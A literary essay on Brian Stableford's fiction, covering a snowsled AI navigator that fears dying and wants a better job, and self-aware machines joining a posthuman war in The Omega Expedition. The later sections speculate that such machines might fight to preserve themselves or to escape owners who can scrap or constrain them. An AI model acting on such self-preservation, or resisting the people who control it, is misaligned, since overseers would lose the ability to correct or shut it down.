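Other people in the novella want to become machines. The Cyborganizers, who campaign for joining living bodies to machinery, attack Gray for treating their subject as a sideline. They base their case on a weakness in genetic engineering. Nobody yet knows whether Gray's generation will live for more than a few centuries, DNA still picks up copying errors, and hundreds or even thousands of people a year die of age-related causes. Silicon lasts longer than flesh, so the Cyborganizers propose to transcribe the personality into a machine and give everyone an afterlife. Later they imagine putting copies of one mind in several bodies, some of which would long outlive the original.

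Gray replies in his last volume that each copy would be a separate individual and would have to face the world alone. This is a good answer to someone who wants never to die, because the original dies anyway, but it is weaker against someone who would be content for a person with the same memories and plans to carry on. Gray doesn't consider that this sort of continuity might be what matters in survival, whether or not the survivor is strictly the same person, as the philosopher Derek Parfit had argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

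He also notes that mechanical "human analogues" and simulated people are already common, but that they and humans have so far been growing apart. The Cyborganizers want to reverse this.

### A conversation under the ice

The only long conversation with a machine comes near the end, when Gray has finished his history and can't find anything else to do. The year must be 3098, because on the same day Earth hears about a discovery made 227 light-years away in 2871. Gray is touring the Russian Arctic in a one-man snowsled when it falls through a cleft in the ice and sinks to the sea bed.

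The sled's AI navigator apologises and says it can keep the air breathable for 48 hours but may not be able to keep the cabin warm for more than 30. Its receiver seems to be damaged, so it can't tell whether anyone has heard its distress call. When Gray suggests that their chances are fifty-fifty, the navigator calls this optimistic and estimates about one in ten, or one in three with luck.

Gray then asks whether the machine is afraid of dying. It answers that it would rather not die, and that it would be prepared to call itself terrified if it weren't philosophically difficult to decide whether machines are self-conscious. When he remarks that he hasn't done much with himself lately, it advises him to try navigating a snowsled. He points out that if somebody moved it into a starship it wouldn't be itself any more, and it says it would gladly take the risk. Gray has had the same choice.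 Engineers could have altered his body for life in space, but he turned it down because he felt he belonged on Earth.

Gray is kind to the machine but privately cynical about it. He tells it that it is sane and that the wait would be much harder if they weren't together. But he attributes its fear to an emergency routine that some "psycho-programmer" wrote to comfort passengers, and he thinks of the machine as a "lying bastard" that will tell him anything he wants to hear.

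His explanation doesn't quite fit. A program designed only to please would have accepted fifty-fifty, and a man trapped under the Arctic ice might not want to hear that his vehicle is terrified. But frightened company had helped Gray before. As a young man he escaped from a capsized ship with an eight-year-old girl, and he believes he would have died without her. A good programmer might know that some passengers stay calmer when they have somebody to reassure. Stableford doesn't settle whether the navigator is frightened or skilfully imitating fear. People who talk to chatbots in 2026 have the same difficulty, because a model that has learned from human writing can describe fear convincingly whether or not it feels any.

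The machine outdoes Gray once, when he tells it that at least he finished his book and it asks whether he is so certain that the book is complete. He treats the question as small talk and explains why no one need add anything. An automatic submarine reaches them within three hours. He then learns that a starship has found a micro-organism that devours all other life and many inorganic substances, and that will one day reach the solar system, so he decides he will have to write another history.

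Nobody in the novella suggests that the navigator has any rights, although in the 1985 book the law has already accepted a machine as a person. The two can be reconciled, because a court could have ruled on one humanoid robot without deciding anything about vehicles such as the navigator's snowsled. Stableford may also have dropped the ruling when he updated the history. The navigator wants to live and would like a better job, which makes it nearly the opposite in temperament of the book's robot who reads Dostoevsky.

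Stableford expanded the novella into *The Fountains of Youth* (2000), which is also written as Gray's autobiography. He brought Gray back in *The Omega Expedition*, which Open Road Media describes as a sequel to that novel.

### The machines of The Omega Expedition

Madoc Tamlin, a 22nd-century fixer, wakes after more than a thousand years in frozen storage and learns that his revival is a test run for that of someone more important, Adam Zimmerman. Zimmerman was a financier who in the 21st century arranged a coup that gave ownership of the Earth to a group called the Secret Masters. He spent the profits on a foundation for research into long life and had himself frozen to wait for the results. Kirkus Reviews' 2002 review of *The Omega Expedition* places Tamlin's awakening in the 33rd century, while Publishers Weekly's review places it in the 35th. The earlier date fits better with a sleep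 of about a millennium.

By then humanity has split into very different posthuman factions, each with its own kind of emortality, and war threatens the solar system. According to Kirkus Reviews, the war would involve "the self-aware ultrasmart machines as well". The reviewer asked why the machines would fight and what they want with Zimmerman and Gray, but left readers to find the answers in the novel.

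Gray's navigator may suggest a motive. If it meant what it said, it wanted to go on existing and to have more choice about what it did. Human owners threaten both wishes, because they can scrap a machine or put a block in it, as Gray did to his simulation. Machines strong enough to defend themselves might see a war among humans as a threat to their survival, or as a chance to free themselves from their owners.

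The navigator may also explain the interest in Gray. He is the leading authority on death, and he once kept a frightened machine company at the bottom of the sea. That would recommend him to other machines, though his memoirs might count against him. The interest in Zimmerman is harder to explain. The factions disagree about the best way to live for centuries, so whichever one the movement's legendary founder chose would gain a valuable endorsement. The machines might want that endorsement for themselves, or to keep it from somebody else. All of this is guesswork from the earlier story, and the novel may give different reasons.

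Kirkus also mentions the Afterlife, voracious virus-like entities that threaten machines and posthumans alike, which sounds like a development of the micro-organism in *Mortimer Gray's History of Death*. If it is, it defeats the Cyborganizers' best argument, that silicon outlasts flesh, because it consumes both. It could also frighten humans and machines into cooperating, as ecological disaster was supposed to do with rival states in the original argument of *The Third Millennium*. In the novella, though, the spores may take anything from a million to a billion years to arrive, which might be too remote to worry even an emortal.

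### The novel he described in 2001

When Stableford outlined *The Omega Expedition* to Morgan, about 21 months before it came out, he didn't mention machine minds. He said that apparent space pirates would kidnap Gray and several revived characters from the earlier books, but that this thriller plot was "a hollow sham". Its purpose was to let a few mortals compare the kinds of emortality on offer and choose one. Stableford planned to develop one option from the alien biology in *Dark Ararat* and another from the flawed emortality in *The Cassandra Complex*.

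Stableford may already have planned to include the machines when he gave the interview, even though he didn't mention them. The Publishers Weekly review of the finished 544-page book also discussed rival kinds of emortality without mentioning machines, so a summary can evidently omit them even when they are in the book. The word "apparently" suggests that somebody other than pirates was behind the kidnapping, and if it was the machines, Stableford had a good reason not to tell an interviewer. Life as a machine may also have been one of the options he had in mind. The interview is therefore better evidence of the novel's intended purpose than of its planned characters.

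The reviewers didn't give away the ending. A reader's blog post, *The Omega Expedition by Brian Stableford* (2008), comes closest, commenting that the world is too complicated for everything to look simple and happy but that "there's at least hope". This presumably rules out a war that kills everybody, but it doesn't reveal whether the machines fought or what they got.

Stableford had campaigned to restore the explanations that had been cut. Kirkus thought the novel worthwhile but complained that his exposition often slowed it to a crawl, which suggests some sympathy with the cuts.

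### Machines with power of their own

The 1985 book seems to have only a handful of thinking machines, and the best-documented event involving any of them is the legal recognition of one as a person. In the 1995 novella they are everywhere, answering calls and steering vehicles, but they work for humans and say "sir". In Stableford's 2002 fiction there are enough self-aware machines to form one side in a war.

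The machines' position has changed even more than their numbers. The machine in the 1985 book depends on people to recognise it. Those that can fight a war across the solar system don't need that recognition, because people negotiate with dangerous machines whether or not they think the machines have minds. In the novella, whether machines are conscious affects only how politely Gray should speak to his sled, but in the novel a wrong answer to that question could presumably get people killed.

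Stableford had reasons to change his mind during those years. Hundreds of millions of people had begun using the internet, and in 1997 a computer had beaten the world chess champion. But he may have changed it less than the fiction suggests. *The Third Millennium* ends in the year 3000, the snowsled sinks in 3098, and *The Omega Expedition* takes place later still, so the machines could have become powerful after 3000 without contradicting the earlier book. He also still thought like a biologist, since one of the worst dangers facing his ultrasmart machines is a kind of germ.
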